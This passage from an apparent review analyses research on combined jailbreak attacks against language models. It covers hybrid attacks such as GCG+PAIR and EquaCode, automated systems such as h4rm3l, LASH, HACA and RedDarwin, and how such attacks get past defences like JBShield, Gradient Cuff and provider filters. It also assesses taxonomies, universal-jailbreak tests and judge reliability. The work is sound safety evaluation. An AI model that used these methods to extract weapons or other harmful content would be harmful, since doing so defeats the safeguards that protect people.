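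The shared code is the framework's core, which handles jobs such as formatting messages, normalising responses, caching and logging. The core is always 2,014 lines long, so an attack with *n* lines of its own has a reuse share of 2,014 / (2,014 + *n*), which depends only on the length of the attack's module. An attack with 430 lines of its own has a reuse share of about 82%, whatever idea it implements, so a high share doesn't show that jailbreaks are mostly variations on one another.

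Mousetrap disguises a request and leads the model through the steps to recover it, while RTS-Attack presents the request as part of a crime report. Although their tactics are quite different, both have a reuse share of 81% because their modules are nearly the same length, at 462 and 464 lines. Across the implementations, the share ranges from 59% for the longest module to 95% for the shortest. Doubling the size of the framework's core would raise the 430-line attack's share to 90% without any change to the attack.

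The reduction in total code needs a similar qualification, because the 9,549 lines include only the attack modules. Adding the core once brings the total to 11,563 lines and the reduction to 49%. Fang and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to removing supporting code that each research team had written for its own experiments. ReNeLLM, for example, shrank from 2,081 lines to 390. A few attacks grew, including Mousetrap, whose original code was in an interactive notebook.

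The figures show that much of the code published with a jailbreak is not specific to it. When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 rewritten attacks under conditions matched to the original papers, the success rates were higher or lower than the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Most attacks evidently did not depend on the supporting code that the rewriting removed.

Two attacks that share a named component may still perform very differently because of small differences in implementation. Fang and colleagues rebuilt each of five attacks twice, once from its paper alone and once with the original code for reference. The average ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and one attack gained almost 49 points. The five were not a random sample, so the typical difference may be smaller. The code mostly clarified details such as default settings and the exact structure of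 a prompt, and seldom added a new mechanism.

Measuring shared tactics would require comparing the attack-specific code in different modules and leaving out the core. Even that comparison could mislead, because two programmers can write the same cipher with no matching lines, and two unrelated attacks may contain the same function for retrying a failed request. Jailbreak Foundry separately classifies its attacks by tactic and search method, without relying on the line counts.

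### How finely to divide an attack

The number of components also depends on how finely one divides an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy of 4 families, 8 categories and 17 mechanisms. Some of the earlier datasets and taxonomies that *Guarding the Guardrails* reviews have 7 or 10 techniques. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (Hossain, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) extracts 912 strategies from a collection of jailbreaks and applies each to 125 requests, producing 114,000 prompts. In the neighbouring field of prompt injection, *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a taxonomy of 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

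Some classification schemes don't show when an attack combines components. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to its dominant mechanism, so an encoded request inside a role-play goes under either encoding or role-play. This suits a benchmark that needs a balanced selection of attacks, but it makes a hybrid look like an attack with a single component. It could also lose a lot of information, since according to Damianakis and Psounis, the median prompt-injection template in an earlier study combined three techniques from two classes. EasyJailbreak lists three of Wei and colleagues' combined attacks as single mutators, alongside plain Base64.

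The measured overlap between two attacks depends on how finely their components are classified. A common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of components that two attacks share by the number of different components in the pair. For example, one attack might combine a persona with Base64, and another a differently worded persona with ROT13. If the only categories are "persona" and "encoding", the attacks share both and the index is 1. If Base64 and ROT13 count as separate components, the attacks share one component out of three and the index is 1/3. If the two personas also count as separate components, the attacks share none and the index is 0.

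The choice of how finely to divide techniques also affects the number of possible attacks. If FAR.AI had counted one of its augmentations as three, each of which an attacker could include or omit, there would be 23 on-off choices instead of 21. There would be four times as many possible sets, even though no new technique had been added.

A finer or more general set of components is not always more useful. When Doumbouya and colleagues restricted h4rm3l's automated search to the two generic primitives, it found weaker attacks, although these primitives can express everything the specialised ones can. The specialised primitives evidently worked better for that search, but they are not necessarily the natural units of a jailbreak. A language model was writing the programs and may have worked better with familiar, clearly named parts. Doumbouya and colleagues suspect that the names themselves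 affect the results.

If jailbreaks have natural units, people working independently should divide the same attack in much the same way. Several studies measure agreement, but on other questions. Two of FAR.AI's annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) when judging whether attacks had succeeded. Hossain and colleagues measured agreement on the type of cyberattack each request concerned. Bugnot and colleagues came closer to testing this when they checked against human labels how well classifiers recognised tactics in finished prompts, but the tactics came from a fixed list.

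Damianakis and Psounis give the most detailed figures on annotator agreement. Three annotators, apparently language models, labelled prompt injections using the same instructions and taxonomy. Their average Jaccard agreement was 0.84 for sub-techniques, 0.90 for techniques and 0.96 for classes. Agreement tends to rise at broader levels because annotators who choose different sub-techniques can still agree on the technique that includes both. The results suggest that annotators can apply existing categories consistently, but they do not show that the annotators would have come up with those categories on their own. Models that follow identical instructions may also make identical mistakes.

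We know of no study in which annotators divide jailbreaks into components without a list to work from, although one may exist. Such a study would have to compare where annotators draw the boundaries before comparing the names they give the parts. Suppose one annotator finds two components in a prompt, a persona that forbids refusals and a Base64 encoding, while another finds three: a persona, a ban on refusals and the encoding. Only the encoding matches, out of four different components, so their Jaccard agreement is 0.25, even though they may agree completely about what each sentence of the prompt does.

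## How are combined attacks put together?

An attacker with a list of components has to decide which to combine. Sometimes researchers choose the combination in advance. In automated systems, a search program, a language model or a coding agent chooses it, usually based on the results of earlier attempts. These systems can try far more combinations, but their reported success rates are harder to interpret, because attacks selected as the best of many tend to look more effective than they are.

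### Pairs that researchers choose in advance

*Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* tests two fixed pairs, each joining GCG to a method that works on the wording of the whole prompt. The first combines GCG with PAIR. The researchers expected each method to make up for the other's faults. GCG needs gradients and produces odd-looking text, while PAIR's repeated rewriting tends to drift from the original request. In the hybrid, a language model writes a prompt, GCG computes a short string to attach to it, and the target's reply guides the next attempt.

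The second pair is GCG and WordGame, which hides the sensitive words of a request behind hints that the target model has to solve. GCG then optimises a string for the resulting prompt. Combining the two required removing some distracting questions from WordGame, because GCG pushes the model towards a particular opening and the questions made replies begin differently.

They tested both hybrids on three small open models, using harmful requests from the SorryBench benchmark. In each cell of the table, the first success rate comes from the Llama Guard judge and the second from a stricter judge trained for SorryBench.

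| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.0% / 75.8% | 9.4% / 31.4% | 23.0% / 58.4% |
| GCG + PAIR | 78.0% / 87.4% | 24.0% / 24.2% | 79.0% / 91.6% |
| WordGame | 66.0% / 83.2% | 37.8% / 56.6% | 39.6% / 82.0% |
| GCG + WordGame | 65.7% / 84.0% | 37.4% / 56.8% | 39.1% / 80.4% |

GCG + PAIR did better than PAIR in five of the six comparisons. The exception was on Llama 2, where the hybrid did better than PAIR under Llama Guard but worse under the other judge. The hybrid stops as soon as Llama Guard accepts a reply, so it may have collected replies that only Llama Guard would accept.

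The comparison with PAIR is also uneven. PAIR's scores came from prompts that other researchers had generated beforehand, while the hybrid could make up to ten attempts in each of five parallel conversations. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra attempts and fresh feedback. The results also don't include GCG alone, so it's unclear whether the hybrid beats both of the attacks it combines.

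Adding GCG to WordGame changed the success rate by less than two percentage points on every model. The researchers say this is because the models usually began their responses by reasoning about the game, which conflicted with the opening that GCG was meant to produce.

Adding defences changed the results. JBShield checks the model's internal activations for signs of a jailbreak, and Gradient Cuff measures how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes around a prompt. On both Llama models, these defences blocked every attack. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 0.04% of the time against JBShield and GCG + PAIR succeeded 37% of the time, while WordGame failed both alone and as a hybrid. Against Gradient Cuff, PAIR and WordGame failed completely alone, but their hybrids succeeded 58% and 57% of the time, respectively.

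The WordGame result fits the layered-safeguards explanation, since GCG helped only when there was a detector to get past. It is less clear why GCG helped. The researchers suggest that a model playing the game shows little sign of refusing at the start of its reply, but the same should be true of WordGame without GCG, which Gradient Cuff blocked. According to a footnote, the Gradient Cuff values come from a different benchmark, so the results may not be directly comparable.

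### Attacks built once and then reused

Choosing pairs by hand limits a researcher to a few combinations. Since h4rm3l represents each attack as a short program, Doumbouya and colleagues could have a language model write new combinations and use scores to choose which to build on. In each round, the language model receives a sample of existing attack programs and writes 20 more. The system tries each new program on five harmful requests, GPT-4 judges the replies, and programs that score above the pool's average become examples for later rounds.

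Doumbouya and colleagues compared choosing the examples at random with two bandit methods for choosing them. The first method rewards a program for its own success rate, and the second rewards it for the success of the programs it helped to inspire. Against GPT-4o, both bandit methods did better than random choice, and the first worked best. By the tenth round, the first method's 20 best attacks had an average success rate above 80%.

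They then ran this method against six models from 2023 and 2024, and retested the ten best attacks for each on 50 requests. The best new attack beat the best of 22 known attacks by 10 percentage points (on GPT-3.5) to 50 (on GPT-4o, where it reached 94%). The figures for the two Claude models are not comparable with the rest because Anthropic noticed the harmful content and added filters to the researchers' account. Even so, one attack reached 82% on Claude 3 Haiku and one reached 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet.

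The retest matters because five requests give only a very rough estimate of an attack's success rate. An attack that works half the time will succeed on all five about 3% of the time, so among a thousand such attacks, around 31 would appear to work every time. Doumbouya and colleagues accepted this imprecision to make each round faster. They report 2,656 new attacks with an estimated success rate of at least 40%, but most of those estimates apparently come from only five requests each.

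Attacks with more primitives generally had higher success rates, which Doumbouya and colleagues take as support for combining primitives. The pattern could also come from the search, because later programs build on examples that have already done well. A long program may therefore succeed because of the examples it builds on rather than its length. Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair without such filtering and found few that beat their stronger member alone.

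The best combinations were also specific to their targets. The ten best attacks on Llama 3 70B did not transfer to the smaller Llama 3 8B, although attacks developed against any of the six models tended to work on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The search needed fewer than ten rounds to get its top attacks above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but more than 60 rounds on Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UNIATTACK, a system meant to produce a single prompt that works on many models. It starts with at least three published attacks aimed at different safeguards: the input filter, the model's own training and the checks on its output. A language model reduces each attack to a one-sentence "feature", either an instruction or a description of the strategy. The system keeps a feature only if it achieves at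 least half the original attack's success rate.

The language model then merges the surviving features into a template and tries to remove contradictions between them. In a small pilot test, the template must beat every attack that contributed to it. The language model revises a template that fails, and after five failures the system starts again from different templates. UNIATTACK is therefore adaptive while it builds an attack. The finished template is static, and the attacker sends it once per request.

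Wang and colleagues tested UNIATTACK with 520 requests to each of nine models, one of which had no safeguards. Its average success rate was 87.17%, compared with 24.99% to 52.95% for four existing attacks. The paper's headline improvement of 64.63% to 248.82% is relative, and the absolute difference is 34 to 62 percentage points. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant model, UNIATTACK succeeded 35.57% of the time, compared with 2.11% for the best of the other attacks.

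These results suggest that a fixed combination can work across several models, but part of the system's advantage comes from its design. It discards any template that fails to beat its sources, and the pilot used a DeepSeek model and Llama 3, both closely related to models among the nine targets. Wang and colleagues report between 1.01 and 2.81 queries per success, which equal 1 divided by the highest and lowest success rates (1/0.99 and 1/0.3557). These figures exclude the queries spent on building and testing the template.

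### A new combination for each request

A fixed attack cannot adjust to a request it handles badly. Nafi, Suya and colleagues (2026) found in *LASH* that the best attack varied with the target and the type of harm. They compared four black-box attacks on six models. TAP, which explores a tree of rewritten prompts, did best on three models, and each of the others did best on one. Their system, also called LASH, is designed to use the strengths of several attacks on every request.

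LASH first runs PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which draws on a library of learned strategies, for a few queries each. A language model then blends some or all of the resulting "seed" prompts into a new prompt according to a set of weights, and a genetic algorithm adjusts the weights based on the target's replies. Because LASH combines finished prompts, it doesn't need to identify the tactics in them.

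On 100 requests to each of six models, LASH had an average success rate of 74.5% according to a language-model judge, and TAP came second with 40.67%. LASH used an average of 30 queries per request, including those for the seeds, and every attack that searches by querying the target had the same limit of 160. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, the text-scrambling FlipAttack scored 81% to LASH's 79%.

In one test of where the gain comes from, Nafi and colleagues gave every seed equal weight, and the success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 85% to 24%. This suggests that the proportions of the blend matter, or at least that searching for them does, since a system with fixed weights has fewer different prompts to try.

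The second test compared LASH with an "oracle" that counts a request as a success if any of its seeds works. This is the right kind of comparison for telling whether the gain comes from combining seeds or from selecting the best one. LASH did better on all six models, scoring 80% on Llama 2 against the oracle's 49%. But the seeds came from at most 20 queries, and LASH could use up to 140 more. A fairer comparison would have divided the same total number of queries among the three source attacks and taken the best result from any of them.

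Some defences reduced LASH's advantage more than others. With a perplexity filter, LASH succeeded 70.83% of the time and the next-best attack 40.67%. When Llama Guard screened both prompts and replies, LASH succeeded only 18% of the time, slightly less than the 18.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo, one of the attacks it combines. LASH may have lost its advantage here because it does not take defences into account when it chooses a blend.

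*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes HACA, a system that attacks models that accept both text and images. HACA's library has 15 text strategies and 15 image strategies, with five of each at three levels: how the attacker arranges the material, how they present its meaning, and how they alter individual characters or pixels. A language model called the planner picks one text strategy and one image strategy from each level. Each attack therefore combines six strategies, and there are 5^6, or 15,625, possible combinations. The planner tries to choose strategies that support each other, such as text and an image that set up the same professional role. Other models then generate the text and image, and the system can make up to ten attempts per request.

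HACA succeeded on an average of 95.48% of 350 requests across five models. Its success rate was 97.71% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 64.57% and 74.57% respectively for Ideator, the strongest competing attack.

To test whether the planner was responsible for HACA's success rate, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with random choice on 50 requests about illegal activities, with GPT-5 as the only target. HACA succeeded on all 50 requests with the planner and on 47 (94%) with random choice. Most of its success rate on this test therefore came from the library, the generating models and the repeated attempts. An attack with only a 25% chance of success per try would reach about 94% in ten independent tries.

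The planner made more difference to efficiency. It needed an average of 1.90 queries per request, while random choice needed 3.24. If those averages include every request, about 53% of the planner's queries succeeded, compared with 29% of the random ones. Allowing up to ten queries hides most of this difference.

Zhao and colleagues also tested HACA on the same 50 requests with parts of the library removed. It succeeded 86% of the time with only the strategies for arranging material, 98% with the strategies for meaning added, and 100% with the character and pixel changes added as well. Text strategies alone succeeded 94% of the time, but image strategies alone succeeded only 24% of the time, because the accompanying text still contained the harmful request in plain words.

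When attacking GPT-5, the planner also never chose 6 of the 30 strategies in the library and chose another 7 fewer than 15 times each. Zhao and colleagues argue that it learned to favour what worked, but its choices only loosely matched success rates. It used one strategy 421 times in combinations that succeeded 43% of the time, and another 262 times in combinations that succeeded 69% of the time.

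### Rewriting the attacks themselves

The systems described so far recombine instructions, text transformations or finished prompts. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RedDarwin*, let a coding agent change the whole procedure, including the order of steps, the search method and what happens after a refusal. They converted 47 published attacks into programs with a common interface, which they call skills. An agent based on the Kimi K3 model then produced new skills in three ways:

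- It revised one existing skill while keeping its central idea.
- It combined two skills, often by building part of one into the other instead of running them in sequence.
- It invented a skill with no assigned parents, after seeing the existing skills and the record of earlier attempts.

Ma and colleagues scored each version on 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using four recent models as targets. The agent read full transcripts of the successes and failures, changed the code and tried again. Under the stated rule, a new skill joined the collection only if its average success rate was higher than that of its parents or, for an invention, that of related skills. When combining skills, the system favoured parents whose earlier offspring had done well, a method taken from h4rm3l.

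The 47 original attacks had an average success rate of 18.8%, and their revised versions averaged 47.3%. Forty-four improved and three got worse. Some changes were very large. For example, an attack that replaces words with emoji rose from 0.5% to 60.5% after the agent rebuilt it around a puzzle made for each request. Ma and colleagues conclude that an attack can stop working while its underlying idea remains useful. But the revision added a good deal to the emoji idea, so the emoji may not account for most of the gain.

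The 15 combinations beat their stronger parent by an average of 10.7 percentage points. Two did worse than their stronger parent, and individual results ranged from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 35. In most cases the parents were already revised skills, so the 10.7 points come on top of the gains from revision. The ten invented skills averaged 83.2%.

RedDarwin's library includes two of the systems described above, LASH and h4rm3l, so its results give a rough idea of how they perform on newer models. In their original form, LASH had an average success rate of 47.0% across the four targets and h4rm3l had 23.5%, with nearly all of h4rm3l's successes on one DeepSeek model. Both rates are lower than in the earlier results, but newer safeguards may not account for the whole drop, because Ma and colleagues used fixed settings and a different judge and set of requests.

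### Why the winners look better than they are

RedDarwin's scores on the 50 AdvBench requests are development results, because the agent used the same requests and models to improve, choose and measure its attacks. This inflates the gains.

First, chance alone can make a revised attack look better than the original. Suppose that ten revised attacks each have a true success rate of 50%, the same as the original. A score based on 200 responses (50 requests to each of four models) has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points if the responses are independent. The highest of the ten scores will be about 55% on average. Someone who keeps only that version will record an improvement of about five points, even though it is no better than the original.

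The second is overfitting. An agent that studies its failures can adapt an attack to the peculiarities of the 50 requests and four models in the test, so some of the improvement may disappear on other requests or models.

Ma and colleagues therefore froze the collection and tested part of it on 50 new requests from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, using the same four models and three that the agent had not seen. They chose the skills by their development scores: the five best original attacks, five revisions, three combinations and three inventions. The 11 evolved skills averaged 76.3%, compared with 38.5% for the five originals.

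Calculating separate averages from their results for each model shows where the evolved skills lost ground.

| Test | Five original attacks | Eleven evolved skills | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development requests, same four models | 50.2% | 91.8% | 41.6 points |
| New requests, same four models | 39.2% | 85.0% | 45.8 points |
| New requests, three new models | 37.5% | 64.6% | 27.1 points |

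Both groups scored lower on new requests, but the evolved skills kept their lead. On new models, the evolved skills lost another 20 points, while the original attacks did almost as well as on the first four models. The new models were therefore not much more resistant in general, and the agent seems to have adapted its attacks to particular models more than to particular requests. In the most extreme case, an invented skill that scored 96.5% in development scored only 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

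The evolved skills still did much better than the originals, so chance and overfitting cannot explain the whole improvement. But the gap between 76.3% and 38.5% is not the average benefit of evolution, because those figures cover only the leading skills and mostly come from different attacks. Only Puzzler appears in both its original and revised forms, and its average on the new requests rose from 26.9% to 70.0%.

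The test provides even less evidence about combining, because it includes only the three combinations with the highest development scores. One of them joins the revised versions of h4rm3l and an attack called Cognitive Overload. It scored 97% in development, two points above its stronger parent. On the new requests it scored 82.0%, while revised Cognitive Overload alone scored 88.0%, the highest average of all 11 evolved skills. The other two combinations kept most of their lead over revised h4rm3l, their stronger parent in development, with leads of 24.5 and 20.5 points falling to 21.1 and 19.4.

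In a separate test, Ma and colleagues gave coding agents the whole collection and let them adapt the skills freely, with at most ten queries to the target per request. The Kimi agent succeeded on 100% of the 50 StrongREJECT requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol among its 1,500 static attacks, but the two findings are compatible because an agent that can choose a different attack for each request does not need one that works on most of them. The two tests also used different requests and judges, and Ma and colleagues note that the agent had developed its skills partly on GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model that may share some of Sol's weaknesses.

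### What each system needs

The systems differ in when they use their queries and in how much earlier work they depend on.

| System | What chooses the combination | Access to the target | Queries to the target | Judge that guides the process | Earlier attacks required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG + PAIR and GCG + WordGame | Researchers, in advance | Gradients, at least from a surrogate | Up to 50 per request with PAIR; one finished prompt with WordGame | Llama Guard with PAIR; none with WordGame | Two |
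| h4rm3l | Language model and bandit selection | Black-box | Up to 100 per round, then one per request | GPT-4 | 22 examples and a set of primitives |
| UNIATTACK | Language model and pilot tests | Black-box | Unreported number to build a template, then one per request | Toxicity classifier and language model | At least three at a time |
| LASH | Genetic algorithm | Black-box | 30 per request on average, 160 at most | GPT-4o-mini | Three working attacks |
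| HACA | Language-model planner | Black-box | Ten per request at most | GPT-4.1 | 30 strategies from published work |
| RedDarwin | Coding agent | Black-box | 200 attack runs to score each version; up to ten queries per request in the final test | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

Only the GCG hybrids need gradients. The researchers left it to later work to test whether these hybrids transfer to commercial models. The other systems need only black-box access, although most rely on other language models to write prompts or code.

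Query counts can mislead if they leave out the queries used to build the attack. At 100 queries a round, 60 rounds of h4rm3l's search take about 6,000 queries, after which each use of the finished attack takes one. LASH needs no such search beforehand, but it has to build its attack again for every request. This difference affects how likely a provider is to notice the attack, as Anthropic did during the h4rm3l experiments. If an attack transfers between models, someone can build it against one provider's model and use it on another's, so the second provider never sees the queries used to build it.

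Nearly all the systems use an automated judge during their search, and in h4rm3l, LASH, HACA and RedDarwin the same judge also produced the reported scores. Such a search collects false positives, and testing on new requests does not remove them. Doumbouya and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against human ones and found that 28% of the responses GPT-4 had labeled harmful were not. Using a second judge that was not part of the search would give some protection. A second judge showed that GCG + PAIR did worse than PAIR on Llama 2.

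All of these systems build on earlier attacks. Even RedDarwin's new attacks came from an agent that could see the existing skills. Ma and colleagues measured how much the skill library helped by giving the Kimi agent 20 requests, with ten queries for each and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target. The agent succeeded on 25% of requests without any skills, 50% with the original 47 attacks, and 75% when the evolved skills were added. The published attacks helped as much as everything RedDarwin added to them, though each gain was only five of the 20 requests.

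## How much does combining add?

To measure what combining two components adds, a tester needs the success rates of the plain request, each component alone, and the two together. All four tests should use the same requests, target model, settings, judge and number of attempts. Designers of automated systems often compare their combination with other people's attacks instead, which can show that it is strong but not how much of its strength comes from combining.

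A tester who has all four rates can subtract the stronger component's rate from the combination's to find what an attacker gains by adding the other component. The interaction is the combination's rate, minus the rates of both components, plus the rate for the plain request. A harder test compares the combination with trying each component separately and keeping whatever works. Trying them separately takes two attempts per request, so the combination should get two as well. If the combination does no better, it may still be convenient, but it hasn't succeeded on requests that its components couldn't handle.

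### An attack built from equations and code

Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) come close to this design in *EquaCode*. Their attack presents a harmful request as an equation whose unknown is the missing steps, and places the equation inside code for the model to complete. They tested the equation alone, the code alone, both together, and a baseline that asks for the steps in ordinary language. They ran each version on 50 requests from AdvBench, with one query per request.

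| Target | Baseline | Equation only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2% | 42% | 66% | 94% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26% | 74% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 74% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 30% | 54% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 16% | 26% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 32% | 54% | 70% |
| Average | 17.3% | 44.7% | 65.7% | 87.3% |

On average, the combination beat the stronger module by almost 22 percentage points. On GPT-4 Turbo it only matched the code module, although Liang and colleagues write that it did better than either module on every target.

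They also describe the result as greater than the sum of its parts. The two modules' average success rates add up to 110%, and no attack can exceed 100%, so the claim makes sense only if it refers to gains over the baseline. The equation module gained 27.3 points and the code module 48.3. Adding both gains to the baseline gives 93%, but the combination reached 87.3%, so on average it gained slightly less than the sum of the two modules' separate gains.

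Results for individual models differ widely from that average. On GPT-4 Turbo, the separate gains predict a success rate of 146%, which is impossible, so the interaction there had to be negative. On GPT-4o mini, where there was more room to improve, they predict 42%, and the combination reached 74%. The equation module succeeded on 8 of the 50 requests to GPT-4o mini and the code module on 13, so at most 21 requests succeeded with either module alone. The combination succeeded on 37, including at least 16 on which both modules had failed. The same calculation gives at least two such requests on GPT-4o and is inconclusive on the other four models.

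The experiment therefore gives good evidence of a real gain on one model and weaker evidence on the others. It has the right four groups, with equal numbers of queries and the same requests and judge. But the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the targets and may have judged its own answers differently. With 50 requests, a result near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. A larger test of the full attack, with 520 requests and GPT-4 as the judge, gave similar rates for the five GPT models, between 81% and 98%. It did not test the modules separately, so it supports the figures for the combination but not the size of the gain.

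The baseline already asks the model to break the request into steps, as both modules do, so the experiment measures what equations and code add to that tactic, not what the whole attack adds to a plain request.

### FAR.AI's test of 1,500 combinations

The July 2026 test by Timm and colleagues covered far more combinations on newer models. It used two pools of variants, the fully specified attacks that FAR.AI builds from its 67 primitives. A program picked the augmentations, transformation and follow-up at random for the 1,000 variants in the random pool. One experienced tester chose parts that usually work in practice for the 500 in the expert pool. Both pools spread their variants roughly evenly over the 23 core strategies, so the expert could not just repeat a favourite strategy.

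The 360 requests covered five domains of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technically specific requests for information with little legitimate use, which outside specialists had reviewed. The other half were less technical but more explicit about their harmful purpose.

Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the testers used three stages. They assessed each variant separately for each model and domain:

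- In the first stage, a variant had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain.
- In the second, it had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests.
- In the third, it counted as universal for that domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 requests.

The headline counts include every variant that was universal in at least one domain. The expert pool was half the size of the random pool, so the counts need to be converted to rates before they are compared.

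| Model | Universal jailbreaks in the random pool | Universal jailbreaks in the expert pool |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The expert pool contained about 6 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok and 13 times as many for Gemini. The ratios by rate are about 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini.

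These large differences measure the value of choosing components well, not of combining them, because both pools consist of combinations and the published results don't include each core strategy on its own. The 385 universal jailbreaks also don't represent 385 separate weaknesses, since the expert used the same successful primitives with many core strategies. When Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, they used the Jaccard index to discount variants that shared many primitives. They estimated that random search would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they estimated that finding a universal jailbreak in any given domain would cost at least $14,200, if one existed.

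The expert's choices seem to have exploited the same weaknesses more effectively instead of finding new ones. Across the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five domains, those with high success rates in the random pool also had high rates in the expert pool (rank correlation 0.93). The expert did not tailor the variants to any model or domain, so someone who did might have found more.

Plain requests rarely worked. The testers sent each one ten times and counted it as a success if any reply passed. Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. The universal jailbreaks therefore got answers to many requests that the models would not otherwise have answered.

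Filters account for some of the differences between models. Claude Fable 5's provider rejected all the plain requests before the model generated any text. The providers of Grok and Gemini did this mostly in biology, where they rejected 81% to 100% of requests. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak for either model. This fits the layered-safeguards explanation, although FAR.AI did not test the models without their filters.

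The judging probably made the counts too low. Three automated judges, all using GPT-5.4 mini, had to agree that a reply was compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, this system wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures but missed 23.6% of successes. If those error rates held for every attack, a variant would need to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Many expert variants reached 75%, so the judges must have missed a smaller share of successes on at least some of the strong attacks. Human labellers found no successes in a sample of 200 responses from older Claude and GPT models, so the judges' miss rate for those model families is unknown.

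The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also don't rule out universal jailbreaks that the sample missed. If none of 1,000 random variants is a universal jailbreak, the true share could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. For FAR.AI's 100 million or more valid variants, a 0.3% share would be at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

### What a marginal lift measures

Timm and colleagues also calculated each primitive's marginal lift, the success rate of variants that include the primitive minus the rate of those that don't. They used only the random pool, in which primitives vary independently. In the expert pool, a useless primitive could have looked effective because the expert usually paired it with good ones.

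The five primitives that the expert favoured most relative to random search all had positive lifts. Five that the expert never used had lifts close to zero or negative. Some primitives helped consistently across Grok, Gemini and the five domains, while others sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

A negative lift means an attacker would usually do better without the component. Separately, *RedEvoAgent* (2026), which describes a system that chooses among attack tools, reports many tests in which GCG and two other automated attacks did worse than no jailbreak at all. The targets were models running as agents inside commercial-style software, and the paper suggests that a suffix or template developed elsewhere made the request look more suspicious. Role-play and scrambled text did better.

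Even a large positive lift doesn't show that a component works especially well with others. In the hypothetical cases below, two components each appear in half the variants, independently of each other.

| Invented case | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Lift of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 0 points |
| Effective only together | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 20 points | 40 points |
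| Each cancels the other | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0 points | −40 points |

The first two cases have the same lifts, although the components depend on each other in only one of them. In the last case, both components have a lift of zero, so a tester who looked only at lifts would discard two tactics that each triple the success rate when used alone.

FAR.AI would have to compare pairs of primitives to find interactions, and the random pool is suitable for this. But the 21 augmentations alone form 210 pairs. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about ten pairs would appear to interact by chance even if none did, so any promising pair would need a second test on new variants.

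### Zero universal jailbreaks and 100% success

RedDarwin's 100% success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with FAR.AI's result of zero, because reaching 100% did not require the same attack to work on most requests. The tests also differed in other ways.

| | FAR.AI | RedDarwin |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Fixed in advance | Chosen and adapted by a coding agent |
| Attempts | One conversation per request, sometimes with a prepared follow-up | Up to ten queries per request |
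| Requests | 360 about weapons and cyberattacks | 50 from StrongREJECT, a general set of harmful requests |
| What counts | One attack that works on at least 75% of requests in a domain | Any attack that works on the request |
| Result on GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak among 1,500 variants | Success on all 50 requests |

The difference in the number of attempts alone could produce both results. An attack that succeeds on 37% of independent tries will succeed at least once in ten tries 99% of the time. As a single fixed attack, it would fall far short of FAR.AI's threshold. The agent had a further advantage because it could read a refusal and change its approach.

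The requests probably mattered too. Timm and colleagues' domains include biological weapons and cyberattacks, the two on which developers have worked hardest. Ma and colleagues found that one of their combined attacks, with its settings fixed, succeeded on all 50 StrongREJECT requests to GPT-5.6 Luna, a model related to Sol. It is unknown whether that attack would also work on FAR.AI's requests. Even with fixed settings, the attack may be adaptive, since RedDarwin's skills can include a search or several exchanges with the target.

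FAR.AI's result suggests that people will struggle to find a ready-made prompt that reliably gets weapons information from Sol, but RedDarwin's suggests that an attacker with a capable agent and a few tries per request can get answers to many other harmful questions.

### How the judge can favour a component

The choice of judge can make one component look much better than another. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model. One attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, under keyword matching, which counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Its success rate fell to 2.7%, and it ranked last, under a stricter judge that also considered how specific and convincing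 the answer was.

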